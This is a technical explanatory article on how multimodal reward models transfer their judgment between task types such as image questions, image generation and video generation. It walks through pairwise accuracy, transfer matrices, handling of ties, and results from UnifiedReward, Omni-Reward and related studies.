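# Generalisation of multimodal reward models across task types

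## What multimodal reward models do and what transfer between task types means

A multimodal reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks other models' outputs by how much people would like them, when the prompt or the output includes images, video or audio. For example, it can pick the better of two answers to a question about a photograph, or the better of two pictures generated from a caption. Developers use these judgments to train image and video generators and chat assistants that accept pictures, because collecting a human judgment every time would be slow and expensive.

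Most early multimodal reward models were built for one kind of task. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) list eight earlier reward models and show which of four tasks each one handles: generating images, answering questions about images, generating video and answering questions about video. Seven handle only one task. The eighth, VisionReward, handles two, but trains a separate model for each. If this pattern holds, every new kind of output needs its own human labels and its own reward model, unless some of what a model learns from one task carries over to another. How much carries over has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what is measured.

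### What the scores are for

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) groups the uses of reward models by whether they happen during a model's training, while it is producing an output, or after the output is complete.

Reinforcement learning is the best-known use of reward models. The model being trained produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for instance, samples several outputs for one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to tune an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on the scores of their own reward model, UnifiedReward.

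A reward model can also create training data. In UnifiedReward, a generator produces ten candidates for a prompt, and the reward model compares them in five pairs to get five winners and five losers. It then scores all ten individually, and the highest-scoring winner and lowest-scoring loser form a new preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains a model on such pairs without using a reward model again.

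Best-of-N selection involves no training at all. The generator produces N outputs and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Even a reward model used for only one kind of task has to generalise. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as reinforcement learning changes the model being trained, its outputs move further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. They are writing about text, but their argument doesn't depend on the outputs being text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Devil Is in the Details* that with multimodal models, if the scores are unreliable on unfamiliar outputs, training can raise the scores without bringing the outputs any closer to what people wanted.

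### Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss and pairwise accuracy

The usual training material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. The usual training objective comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(chosen) for the score of the output with the winning label and r(rejected) for the score of the other. The loss on that pair is

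−log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. One can read that number as the probability that a person would pick the first output over the second.

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference is 1, sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, sigmoid(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and a pair scored in the wrong order affects the weights more than a pair scored in the right order.

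The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 produce the same loss as 2 and 1. The two outputs always answer the same prompt, so the loss doesn't tie the score of a good video to the score of a good answer about a photograph. A reward model could rank outputs perfectly within each task and still give scores that can't be meaningfully compared across tasks. Experiments on transfer therefore compare rankings within a task instead of raw scores.

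The standard measure of those rankings is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled winner higher. If r(chosen) exceeds r(rejected) in 640 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 64%. Among other things, accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. When the test excludes ties, guessing gives 50%.

### Discriminative and generative reward models

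A discriminative reward model gives each response a numerical score. Researchers usually build one from a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs the score. Li, Wen and colleagues attached a single linear layer to InternVL2-8B. *BaseReward* (2025) adds two layers to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trains on 2.8 million preference pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) freezes the underlying model and trains only a small scoring head on constructed comparisons, so it needs fewer human labels.

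A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Any capable vision-language model can serve as one if prompted to compare two answers, though special training tends to help. Some systems are hybrids, such as MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, which writes an analysis and then passes it to a scoring layer.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, trained a discriminative and a generative reward model. The discriminative model learned from the full set of 317,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The generative model, which writes out its reasoning and then names a winner, was trained on only 10,000 examples, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it when its winner matched the label. On their benchmark, with ties excluded, the discriminative model scored 73.68% and the generative one 69.71%. These scores are weak evidence about the two designs, because the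 models started from different base models, the discriminative one had about thirty times as much data, and only one of them was tested on audio.

A generative model's results also depend on how it is asked to judge. One can show it both outputs and ask which is better (pairwise scoring), or ask it to grade each output separately and then compare the grades (pointwise scoring). Jin and colleagues tried both methods on six models, and the pairwise results were 18 to 29 points higher for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rose from 53.30% with pointwise scoring to 71.60% with pairwise scoring. These models can also favour whichever answer comes first, so *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models judge answers about images, runs each comparison five times in random order and takes the majority verdict.

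### Nine task types

A task type is a kind of work that a reward model judges, defined by its input and output. The most complete list in common use comes from Jin and colleagues' benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 human-labelled pairs across nine task types.

| Task type | Input | Output | Group | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text | text | text | text only | 417 |
| Image question answering | text, image | text | understanding | 528 |
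| Video question answering | text, video | text | understanding | 443 |
| Audio question answering | text, audio | text | understanding | 357 |
| Text-to-image | text | image | generation | 509 |
| Text-to-video | text | video | generation | 529 |
| Text-to-audio | text | audio | generation | 411 |
| Text-to-3D | text | 3D object | generation | 302 |
| Image editing | text, image | image | generation | 229 |

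The most important division is between understanding tasks, whose output is text about an image, video or sound, and generation tasks, whose output is an image, video, sound or 3D object. In an understanding task, the text may be wrong about the given image, whereas a generated image may fail to match its prompt, or may match it but be ugly or misshapen.

One might expect some transfer between judging generation and judging understanding, because both require checking words against pictures. The inputs can also look almost the same. UnifiedReward receives an image and a caption for generation, and an image, a question and a response for understanding. But one might not expect too much transfer, because spotting a bad step in a geometry answer has little in common with noticing that a hand has six fingers.

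The list is a rough classification. Text-to-text covers open questions, coding and reasoning, which are quite different kinds of work. The 3D objects reach the reward model as rendered views from several angles, so in practice it judges images. The list also leaves out some outputs, such as video generated together with its soundtrack. *VA-Judger* (2026) covers this case, in which a judge has to decide whether the sound and the picture belong to the same event.

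### Four changes that papers call generalisation

A paper's claim that a reward model generalises may mean any of four things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

A reward model can fail badly on a new dataset even within one task type, although this looks like the mildest kind of change. Li, Wen and colleagues worked with three collections of preference pairs, all text answers about images, that differ mainly in how they were built. One of them, POVID, creates rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. A reward model trained on POVID scored 100.0% on unseen POVID pairs but 47.8% on one of the other collections. The researchers trace much of this kind of failure to text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that predict the label in one dataset without the image.

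A new task type changes what the reward model has to judge. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on answers to questions about images and then tested it on pairs of generated images. Both tasks involve text and images, but in the test the model had to rank images instead of answers.

In transfer to a new modality, the test includes a type of input that the preference data lacked. Jin and colleagues trained a discriminative reward model on text, images and video, but no audio. It still scored 75.45% on audio question answering with ties excluded, compared with 69.76% for its base model. The base model could already process audio, so only preferences about audio were missing. Moving from text to images is also a change of modality. *MSRL* (2026) uses this transfer by first strengthening a reward model's reasoning on text, so that a final round of training on multimodal data needs far fewer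 multimodal examples.

The last change keeps the outputs the same but changes the criterion for judging them. One portrait may be better than another on symmetry but worse on lighting. Every pair in Omni-RewardBench comes with a written criterion. Jin and colleagues first asked each model which output it would pick without seeing the criterion. They then split the pairs by whether this pick matched the correct answer under the criterion, and measured accuracy on each group with the criterion shown. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting pairs than on the matching ones, by 26.32 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures probably overstate the effect of the criterion itself, because some pairs are hard either way, and a model that gets a hard pair wrong without the criterion will often get it wrong with it.

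Experiments tend to make several of these changes at once. Moving from image questions to text-to-audio changes both the modality and the task type, and a new task type nearly always comes with a new dataset and new annotators. A drop in accuracy after such a move does not by itself show which change caused it.

### Transfer and how to read a transfer matrix

Transfer is the change in accuracy on one task type that training on another task type causes:

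transfer from A to B = accuracy on B after training on A − accuracy on B before any reward training

Transfer is negative when accuracy falls. To measure transfer for several tasks at once, researchers fill in a transfer matrix, with training sets as rows, test sets as columns and accuracy in each cell. The invented two-by-two example below includes the untrained model as an extra row.

| | Tested on image questions | Tested on image generation |
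|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52 | 58 |
| Trained on image questions | 74 | 63 |
| Trained on image generation | 49 | 70 |

Reading down a column shows the transfer between task types. Training on image questions raises accuracy on image generation from 58 to 63, a transfer of +5. Training on image generation lowers accuracy on image questions from 52 to 49, a transfer of −3. Transfer can therefore help in one direction and hurt in the other. Training directly on the tested task raises accuracy by 22 points for image questions and 12 for image generation, so the 5-point transfer to image generation is a bit under half the gain from direct training.

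Comparing scores along a row gives the generalisation gap. The model trained on image questions scores 74 on image questions and 63 outside them, a gap of 11 points, which is compatible with a transfer of +5. I think a good part of the apparent disagreement in this literature arises because papers subtract different pairs of scores. Li, Wen and colleagues report gaps, comparing tests on data from the same source with tests on data from other sources. Wang and colleagues publish a matrix with an untrained row, so readers can compute transfer from it.

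Home-cell scores also deserve caution, because a high one may partly reflect a familiar dataset. In Li, Wen and colleagues' matrix, every home cell is an in-distribution test on held-out pairs from the training source. In Wang and colleagues' matrix, this is true of video understanding, where the training and test pairs both come from ShareGPTVideo, but not of image understanding, where the training pairs come from LLaVA-Critic and the test is VL-RewardBench.

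Small differences may also be noise. With 500 test pairs and an accuracy near 60%, sampling error alone is about 4 points in either direction. On Omni-RewardBench's 229 image-editing pairs, it is more than 6 points.

### Why the starting point and the 50% line both matter

The meaning of a +10-point transfer depends on the starting accuracy. A rise from 50% to 60% takes a model from guessing to modest skill. A rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of its errors. A rise from 30% to 40% still leaves it worse than chance.

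A benchmark by Li, Wei and colleagues is an example of the last case. To make it hard, they ran four small vision-language models over a large pool of pairs for two of its three categories and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. People then checked the labels. The filter removed every pair that any of the four got right, so small models do badly on the rest. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which is closely related to one of the four, scores 20.1% on the category about hallucinated image content and 32.2% on general questions, but 57.1% on the reasoning category, which was not filtered this way. It scores 29.6% overall.

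Wang and colleagues use the same model as their untrained baseline, and training it on image generation alone raises its score on this benchmark to 41.0%. That is a transfer of +11.4 points by the definition above, but the result is still worse than guessing. A model whose verdicts became completely random would show a "transfer" of about +20 points. A rise towards 50% may therefore mean only that the model has stopped making a systematic error, and its score must pass 50% to show that it can pick winners on that test.

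Ties can also distort the starting point. Jin and colleagues score every model twice, once on all pairs, with "tie" as a third possible verdict, and once with the tied pairs removed. Their untrained base model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, scores 21.90% on text-to-audio with ties and 54.80% without. After training on text-only preference pairs, it scores 55.96% with ties and 58.08% without. The measured transfer from text to audio generation is therefore about 34 points with ties and about 3 without.

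The smaller number is more credible. Judging by the percentages, only about 15 of the 411 audio pairs are ties. The untrained model gets 217 of the other 396 right when it has to choose a winner. If it had never answered "tie", it would have scored about 53% on the full set instead of 21.90%. The trained model gets 230 right whether or not the tied pairs are included. Training on text therefore accounts for at most 13 more correct verdicts, a difference so small that it could easily be chance.

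## Evidence that learning one task helps with another

The most direct evidence that judgment carries over between task types comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained one version of UnifiedReward on each of four task types and tested every version on all four. Each version beat the untrained model on every test, including the three it wasn't trained for. The improvement is hard to interpret, though, because the untrained model scores close to chance on three of the tests and far below chance on the other. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting systematic errors.

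### The data behind UnifiedReward

Wang and colleagues combined eight existing datasets into about 236,000 examples. Some are preference pairs, and the rest are single outputs with a score.

| Task type | Pairs | Single scored outputs | Total | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | LLaVA-Critic |
| Video understanding | 17,000 | 34,000 | 51,000 | ShareGPTVideo |
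| Image generation | 36,000 | 32,700 | 68,700 | EvalMuse, HPD, Open-Image-Preferences |
| Video generation | 10,000 | 56,600 | 66,600 | VideoDPO, LiFT-HRA, VideoFeedback |

UnifiedReward is a generative reward model built on LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an open vision-language model from 2024. It learns to write its verdicts as text. For a pair of outputs, the verdict is a fixed sentence naming the better one, sometimes with a justification. Training therefore teaches the model how to answer as well as which outputs to prefer, and learning to answer better could help on every task.

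### The transfer matrix

The matrix below gives pairwise accuracy in percent, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Trained on | Image understanding (VL-RewardBench) | Video understanding (ShareGPTVideo) | Image generation (GenAI-Bench) | Video generation (VideoGen-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| Image understanding | 47.4 (+17.8) | 61.5 (+13.3) | 61.8 (+8.6) | 52.5 (+2.3) |
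| Video understanding | 40.2 (+10.6) | 74.2 (+26.0) | 57.5 (+4.3) | 57.8 (+7.6) |
| Image generation | 41.0 (+11.4) | 55.8 (+7.6) | 64.0 (+10.8) | 55.2 (+5.0) |
| Video generation | 36.0 (+6.4) | 62.7 (+14.5) | 60.2 (+7.0) | 62.4 (+12.2) |
| All four | 66.1 (+36.5) | 84.0 (+35.8) | 70.9 (+17.7) | 79.3 (+29.1) |

Wang and colleagues label the last column "GenAI Video", which would mean the video part of GenAI-Bench, but the label appears to be wrong. In their main results, the untrained model, the model trained on video generation and the full UnifiedReward score 50.2%, 62.4% and 79.3% on VideoGen-RewardBench, a separate set of 26,500 video pairs, matching the matrix exactly. On GenAI-Bench video, they score 51.4%, 69.4% and 77.2%. If the whole column comes from VideoGen-RewardBench, the gains still hold, but the matrix contains no evidence about transfer to GenAI-Bench video.

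All twelve transfer results show gains, ranging from 2.3 to 14.5 points and averaging 8.2. Training on the tested task itself gains an average of 16.7 points, about twice as much. Some transfers come closer to matching direct training. For example, training on image understanding raises accuracy on image generation from 53.2% to 61.8%, about four fifths of the gain from training on image generation directly.

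Training on an image task seems to help most with the other image task, and the same holds for video. On each of the four tests, the most useful of the three other training sets is the one that shares the test's medium. Its lead over the runner-up is only 0.8 to 2.6 points, and sampling error on the two understanding tests is about 3 points, so no single test is strong evidence. But if the medium made no difference, the chance of the same-medium set coming first on all four tests would be only about 1 in 81. Wang and colleagues report one figure for each combination of training set and test, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

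Both generation columns leave out tied pairs. With ties included, the model trained on image generation scores 39.4% on GenAI-Bench images and the untrained model scores 39.7%, so the first model's 10.8-point gain on its own task disappears. The full UnifiedReward scores 54.8%. The generation columns measure how well a model picks the better of two unequal images or videos, and a model can improve at that without getting better at recognising ties.

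### Why the VL-RewardBench gains are hard to interpret

On VL-RewardBench, all four single-task models score below 50%, even the one trained on image understanding. The scoring protocol explains at most a little of the gain. Li, Wei and colleagues, who built the benchmark, shuffle the answers and take a majority of five votes. Wang and colleagues also shuffle the answers but don't say whether they take a majority of five votes. In every category, their scores for the untrained model match those that Li, Wei and colleagues published, so they probably copied the scores rather than rerunning the model.

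If so, the trained and untrained models may have been tested with different prompts and numbers of votes. When Li, Wei and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to five, the accuracy of two large open models fell by 1.7 and 2.6 points. A difference of that size could explain part of the 6.4-point transfer from video generation, but not most of the 17.8-point gain from image understanding.

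The reported overall scores also differ from the average of the three category scores weighted by the benchmark's published category sizes. That average is 43.8% for the image-understanding model, against a reported 47.4%, and 71.2% for the full UnifiedReward, against a reported 66.1%. Either way, the first model scores below 50% and the second well above it.

Formatting errors probably don't explain the low starting score. If the untrained model often gave unreadable answers, it should score poorly in every category, but it gets 57.1% on reasoning. A bias towards the first answer can't explain the low score either, because random ordering puts the right answer first about half the time, so this bias would pull the score towards 50%.

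A better explanation is that the filter on the general and hallucination categories kept only pairs that a model closely related to LLaVA-OneVision 7B had got wrong. Almost any change to LLaVA-OneVision 7B will lead it to get some of these pairs right, even if the change doesn't make it a better judge overall.

The category scores fit this explanation. After training on image understanding, accuracy rises from 32.2% to 47.6% on general questions and from 20.1% to 38.3% on hallucinations. On reasoning, the one category without the filter, it falls from 57.1% to 54.5%, a change within sampling error. All three scores move towards 50%, as they would if the trained model kept some of its old judgements and replaced the rest with random guesses. Real learning could produce similar figures, since a model that got better at spotting invented objects would also score higher on hallucinations. The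 published breakdown doesn't cover the other three single-task models, so it can't show whether their gains follow the same pattern.

The full UnifiedReward scores 78.4% on the 749 hallucination pairs, which is too high to be chance. Training on all four tasks clearly taught it something about these pairs, but the single-task results leave it unclear whether any one of the other tasks would have done so alone.

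An outside test suggests that the filter also inflates the full model's gain, which was 36.5 points on VL-RewardBench. Jin and colleagues tested UnifiedReward and its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on image questions from their own benchmark, where the base model starts above chance. With ties excluded, the base model scored 57.67% and UnifiedReward 59.77%, a gain of about 2 points. The percentages imply nine more correct verdicts out of 430. UnifiedReward was not trained to follow the benchmark's written criteria, so the test may understate its ability. A later version, UnifiedReward1.5, scored 67.39%.

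### Better judgment or practice at comparing

The other three tests give better evidence of transfer. On these, the untrained model picks the winner between 48.2% and 53.2% of the time. Models trained only on other tasks pick it more often, with all nine results between 52.5% and 62.7%.

Still, a model may score near 50% either because it can't tell which output is better, or because it has some ability to tell but rarely uses it, for example if it tends to pick the first output regardless of content. Training on any kind of comparison could fix the second problem, and the model would then improve on all four tests without learning anything new about what people like in an image or a video.

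Two experiments could help distinguish these explanations. The first is to show the untrained model every pair in both orders and measure its accuracy only on pairs where it picks the same output both times. If that accuracy were already around 60%, most of the apparent transfer would be knowledge the model had before training. The second is to train the model on comparisons without images. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment, but Jin and colleagues came close to the second when they trained a model only on text pairs, with mixed results for judging images and video.

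A developer who only wants a working reward model may not care much whether an 8-point gain comes from learning to compare or from learning what people prefer, but the difference matters for predicting future gains. Gains from learning what people prefer should shrink less with a base model that is already good at comparing, because such a model has little left to learn about comparison itself.

### Training on two tasks at once

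Wang and colleagues also added a second task to each single-task model. In the table below, the "same medium" column covers pairs of image tasks or pairs of video tasks, and the "same kind" column covers pairs of understanding tasks or pairs of generation tasks. The tests are the same as in the matrix.

| Judged task | Trained on that task alone | Plus same medium | Plus same kind | All four tasks |
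|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 47.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 66.1 |
| Video understanding | 74.2 | 78.6 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Image generation | 64.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Video generation | 62.4 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 79.3 |

Adding any second task to the training helped, and training on all four tasks helped more. The more helpful addition was usually a task of the same kind, whereas in the matrix it was always one with the same medium. For example, adding the task of judging generated images raised the score for judging generated video by 8.3 points, while adding questions about video raised it by only 2.5.

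The amount of data may explain part of the difference. In three of the four rows, the more helpful partner task is also the one with more examples. This is clearest for video generation, where the test consists of pairs and the training set has only 10,000 of them. Adding image generation brings in 36,000 more pairs, while adding video understanding brings in 17,000. The larger gain from image generation could come from what generated images and videos have in common, or simply from about twice as many added pairs.

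### More updates, more examples or more tasks

UnifiedReward trains on roughly four times as much data as the average single-task model, so it gets more updates to its weights. Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra updates explain its lead by repeating each single-task dataset until its model had received as many updates as UnifiedReward. For image understanding, this meant going through the same 50,000 examples nearly five times as often.

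The extra updates did little.

| Test | Single task | Single task, equal updates | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| Video understanding | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Image generation | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Video generation | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

The repeated data added between 0.7 and 1.6 points, and the full mixture stayed 5.9 to 17.1 points ahead, so longer training alone doesn't account for UnifiedReward's advantage.

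However, the control doesn't account for the number of distinct examples. The image-understanding model is trained on only 50,000, while UnifiedReward is trained on 236,000. A model learns less from the fifth pass over an example than from a new one, so the mixture might do better just because it has more distinct examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to synergy between tasks, but this control can't establish that. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of distinct examples.

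Two other results suggest that the amount of training data doesn't fully explain performance on image understanding. LLaVA-Critic, the reward model that accompanies the dataset of 113,000 examples from which Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000, scores 46.9% on VL-RewardBench. The model trained on the smaller sample scores 47.4%, so more examples from the same source seem to add little. In a test of unbalanced mixtures, Wang and colleagues' smallest model, trained on 10,000 examples of each task, scored 58.1%. That is more than 10 points above the single-task model, with 10,000 fewer examples in total.

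This is decent evidence that varied training data helps, but the benefit may not come from the variety of tasks. All the image-understanding examples come from a single dataset, so adding the other tasks also adds seven new datasets with different prompts and ways of labelling. A model trained only on image understanding, but with examples from eight datasets, might do as well as UnifiedReward on that task. Separating the two effects would require varying the number of datasets while keeping the task fixed. VL-RewardBench is also a poor test of this, because its filter makes gains hard to interpret.

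### Scores that rise together across models

Jin and colleagues looked for shared skills in another way. They scored many reward models on the nine task types in their benchmark and calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores on each pair of tasks. The correlation is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

The correlations range from 0.8 to 0.9 among text, image and video understanding, and are mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 among image, video and 3D generation. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models learn patterns shared by related tasks and could generalise between them.

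The correlations are compatible with transfer between tasks but don't measure it, because they compare different models rather than one model before and after training. Some of those models are better at everything. With ties excluded, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL scores 68.58% on text, 60.00% on video questions and 52.15% on image generation, while the 32B version, which is a stronger model in general, scores 86.34%, 77.37% and 70.29%. A sample with many model families like this would show high correlations even if training on one task never helped with another.

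A reward model trained on a narrow set of data can be much better at some tasks than others. PickScore, which learned only from preferences between generated images, scores 69.61% on image generation, 49.18% on text and 75.97% on video generation, where GPT-4o scores 73.18%. Since PickScore trained on no videos, its video score suggests that learning to judge images may help with judging video. But Jin and colleagues don't report a score for the model PickScore started from, so their results can't show how much of its skill with video came from the image preferences.

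Scores for UnifiedReward and its base model on the same benchmark allow a proper before-and-after comparison. UnifiedReward was not trained on five of the nine task types, and both models have scores on three of those five: text, text-to-3D and image editing. With ties excluded, accuracy on text-to-3D rises from 43.94% to 68.56%, or 65 more correct verdicts out of 264. Accuracy rises from 66.67% to 68.58% on text and from 43.48% to 46.86% on image editing, but each of these gains amounts to seven more correct verdicts and could easily be due to chance.

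UnifiedReward's one large gain is on 3D objects, which it receives as rendered images, so they resemble the generated images it was trained on. Image editing also involves generated images, but the model has to compare each result with the original picture and decide whether the right things changed. UnifiedReward was not trained to do this, and its score on image editing remains below 50%.

### Results on newer base models

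LLaVA-OneVision-7B is an old and fairly weak base model by 2026 standards. Newer models are much more accurate judges before any reward training. On Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 65.53% on image generation and 64.59% on video generation, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores about 52% on each. If much of the transfer in the matrix came from learning to compare outputs, newer models should show less of it.

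Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward on Qwen2.5-VL in three sizes. The 7B version scores 76.0% on GenAI-Bench images and 77.7% on VL-RewardBench, well above the original, and the 32B version scores higher still. They present this as the same improvement on a stronger base. But they did not compare these models with the Qwen models before this training, or with Qwen models trained on a single task. The results therefore show that the full mixture produces good reward models on a newer base, but not how much the tasks helped each other.

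Comparing Jin and colleagues' generative reward model with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gives a rough before-and-after test. The training data covered text, image questions, image generation and video generation. On task types outside that data, again with ties excluded, accuracy rose from 64.77% to 72.35% for text-to-3D and from 50.72% to 55.56% for image editing, but fell from 78.95% to 75.53% for video questions. The text-to-3D gain is less than a third of UnifiedReward's. This fits the idea that a better base model has less to gain, although the two reward models also differ in training method and amount of data.

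*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* added a small scoring head to a frozen Qwen3-VL model and trained the head to prefer a real caption to an altered copy, in which, for instance, a red fence had become a blue one. This training included no generated images. The head was then tested on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which includes image generation and editing. With the 32B model, it matched GPT-4o on image editing. Training on an understanding task therefore helped with a generation task, but only when the model was large enough.

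The head also gives some support to the view that transfer brings out knowledge the model already has. The underlying model never changed, so training could only teach the head to detect signs of accuracy in what the model already computed. This knowledge was also easy to elicit by prompting. When asked to compare the outputs, the same 32B model averaged 64.6% across the benchmark's four tasks, while the head averaged 59.9%.

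The strongest evidence against mutual benefit on newer base models concerns the opposite direction, from generation to understanding. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested HPSv3, an image-generation reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with more than a million preference pairs. Given an image with one correct and one incorrect caption, HPSv3 scored the correct caption higher 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the original Qwen model. The reward training had damaged the model's understanding of image content, even though it raised accuracy at predicting which generated image people preferred from 56.6% to 66.8%.

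Su and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained Qwen3-2B themselves on a different set of image preferences. They think this happens because two generated images usually differ in style and visual flaws as well as in how well they match the prompt. A model can therefore predict many of the labels from looks alone, so training does little to reinforce checking the details.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose image-generation training raised image understanding by 11.4 points, but the tests are quite different. Matching captions to images is a more basic skill than judging two answers to a question, and a model that starts at 89.4% can lose many more points than one that starts at 29.6%. The form of the output may matter too. HPSv3 scores images through a new layer, while UnifiedReward answers in words, as its base model did. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B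 through its probability of answering "Yes", it kept most of its visual understanding but was about 2 points worse at predicting preferences.

Changing the training data gave a better result. Existing visual-question datasets were converted into 37,444 pairs in which the image stays the same and only the caption differs, so a model can't choose between them by how the image looks. When these pairs made up about a quarter of the training data, Qwen3-2B reached 66.3% on human image preferences, roughly level with HPSv3, and understood images much better than the other preference-trained reward models in the comparison.

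## Where transfer stops or turns negative

Training a reward model on one kind of task can make it worse at judging another. Su and colleagues found that training on image preferences made HPSv3 worse at understanding image content. Jin and colleagues trained the same base model on different parts of their data and scored each version on all nine task types. The version trained only on generated images and videos became much better at judging 3D objects and much worse at judging text.

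### Training on one part of the data

The four discriminative models all start from MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images, video and audio. The first was trained on about 74,000 pairs of text answers, the second on 161,000 pairs of answers to questions about images, and the third on 82,000 pairs of generated images or videos, 12,000 of them videos. The fourth was trained on all of these. The researchers froze the image and audio encoders, so training changed only how the model uses their output.

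The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, leaving out tied pairs.

| Judged task | Untrained | Trained on text | Trained on image questions | Trained on image and video generation | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text | 74.04 | 85.25 | 85.79 | 59.84 | 85.79 |
| Image questions | 66.05 | 67.20 | 73.72 | 55.35 | 72.79 |
| Video questions | 71.58 | 76.84 | 77.89 | 59.74 | 79.47 |
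| Audio questions | 69.76 | 74.55 | 74.25 | 63.47 | 75.45 |
| Text-to-image | 58.50 | 51.47 | 47.62 | 67.80 | 67.12 |
| Text-to-video | 61.16 | 49.79 | 54.94 | 73.61 | 72.75 |
| Text-to-audio | 54.80 | 58.08 | 63.64 | 58.84 | 66.41 |
| Text-to-3D | 54.92 | 56.06 | 57.95 | 77.27 | 77.65 |
| Image editing | 48.79 | 59.90 | 61.35 | 65.70 | 65.70 |

Training on generated images and videos lowers accuracy by 6 to 14 points on all four tasks whose output is text, and raises it on the other five. Training on text or on image questions raises accuracy on every task with text output, but lowers it by 6 to 11 points on text-to-image and text-to-video.

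Before training on text, the model had some skill at choosing between generated images, but those last losses leave it close to guessing. With about 450 pairs in each test, sampling error is between 4 and 5 points, so three of the four scores can't be distinguished from 50% and the fourth is barely above it.

Image editing is an exception to the pattern, because training on text alone raises the image-editing score by 11 points. A difference in how the models judge edits may explain the gain. The untrained model is given the original image and both edits at once, and does no better than chance. The trained versions score one edit at a time, which may be easier.

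### How ties distort the comparison

In Jin and colleagues' main results, which include tied pairs, training on generated images and videos raises scores for 3D judging from 37.09% to 67.55%, but lowers them for text judging from 61.39% to 52.28% and for image questions from 51.89% to 45.83%. The directions match the table above, but the gain is larger and the losses are smaller.

The difference comes from how each model's ties are determined. A discriminative model produces only two scores, so the researchers choose how close the scores must be to count as a tie, using whichever threshold gives the highest accuracy on the test itself. If the model is bad at spotting ties, the threshold can drop to zero, and this weakness then lowers its accuracy only on pairs that really are tied. The untrained model writes its verdict in words, so it has no threshold to adjust, and it also loses a point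 whenever it writes "tie" for a pair that has a winner.

Including or excluding ties can reverse the sign of a result. Training on text seems to improve text-to-video judging from 39.70% to 43.86% when ties are included, but accuracy falls from 61.16% to 49.79% when they are excluded. Judging by the percentages, 63 of the 529 video pairs are ties. The untrained model picks the winner in 285 of the other 466 pairs when it has to choose, but gets only 210 of the 529 right when it may answer "tie". The text-trained model gets 232 right either way. If the untrained model had never answered "tie", it would have scored 53.9% on the full set, 10 points above the text-trained model.

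The same effect explains the untrained model's 21.90% on text-to-audio. On 3D objects, it accounts for about 11 of the 30 points that training on generated images and videos appears to add. The remaining gain of about 20 points is still the largest from transfer between task types in the experiment.

Even with ties removed, the comparison isn't perfectly fair. The untrained model compares two outputs side by side and writes a critique of each, while the trained versions score each output alone through a new layer. That layer starts with no training on preferences, and in the text-only version it never receives a generated image during training. Some of the negative transfer may therefore come from replacing a written comparison with a score. This problem doesn't affect the differences between the trained versions, which are just as large. On text, for example, the version trained on generated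 images and videos scores 25 points below the one trained on text.

### What the model may have lost

Much of the fall in text accuracy may come from trouble applying the benchmark's written criteria, rather than from forgetting how to recognise a good answer. Jin and colleagues also trained a version on all four kinds of data but left out the pairs with written criteria. It scored only 62.30% on text, close to the 59.84% of the version trained without text pairs. The version trained on generated images and videos did see about 17,000 image pairs with written criteria, but what it learned from them seems not to have carried over to text.

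The results for image questions are harder to reconcile with earlier evidence. Training on image understanding raised accuracy on generated images by 8.6 points in Wang and colleagues' transfer matrix, but lowers it by 10.9 points here. The starting points explain part of the conflict, since Wang and colleagues' untrained model was already near chance and its accuracy had little room to fall, but they don't explain why one model ended at 61.8% and the other at 47.62%.

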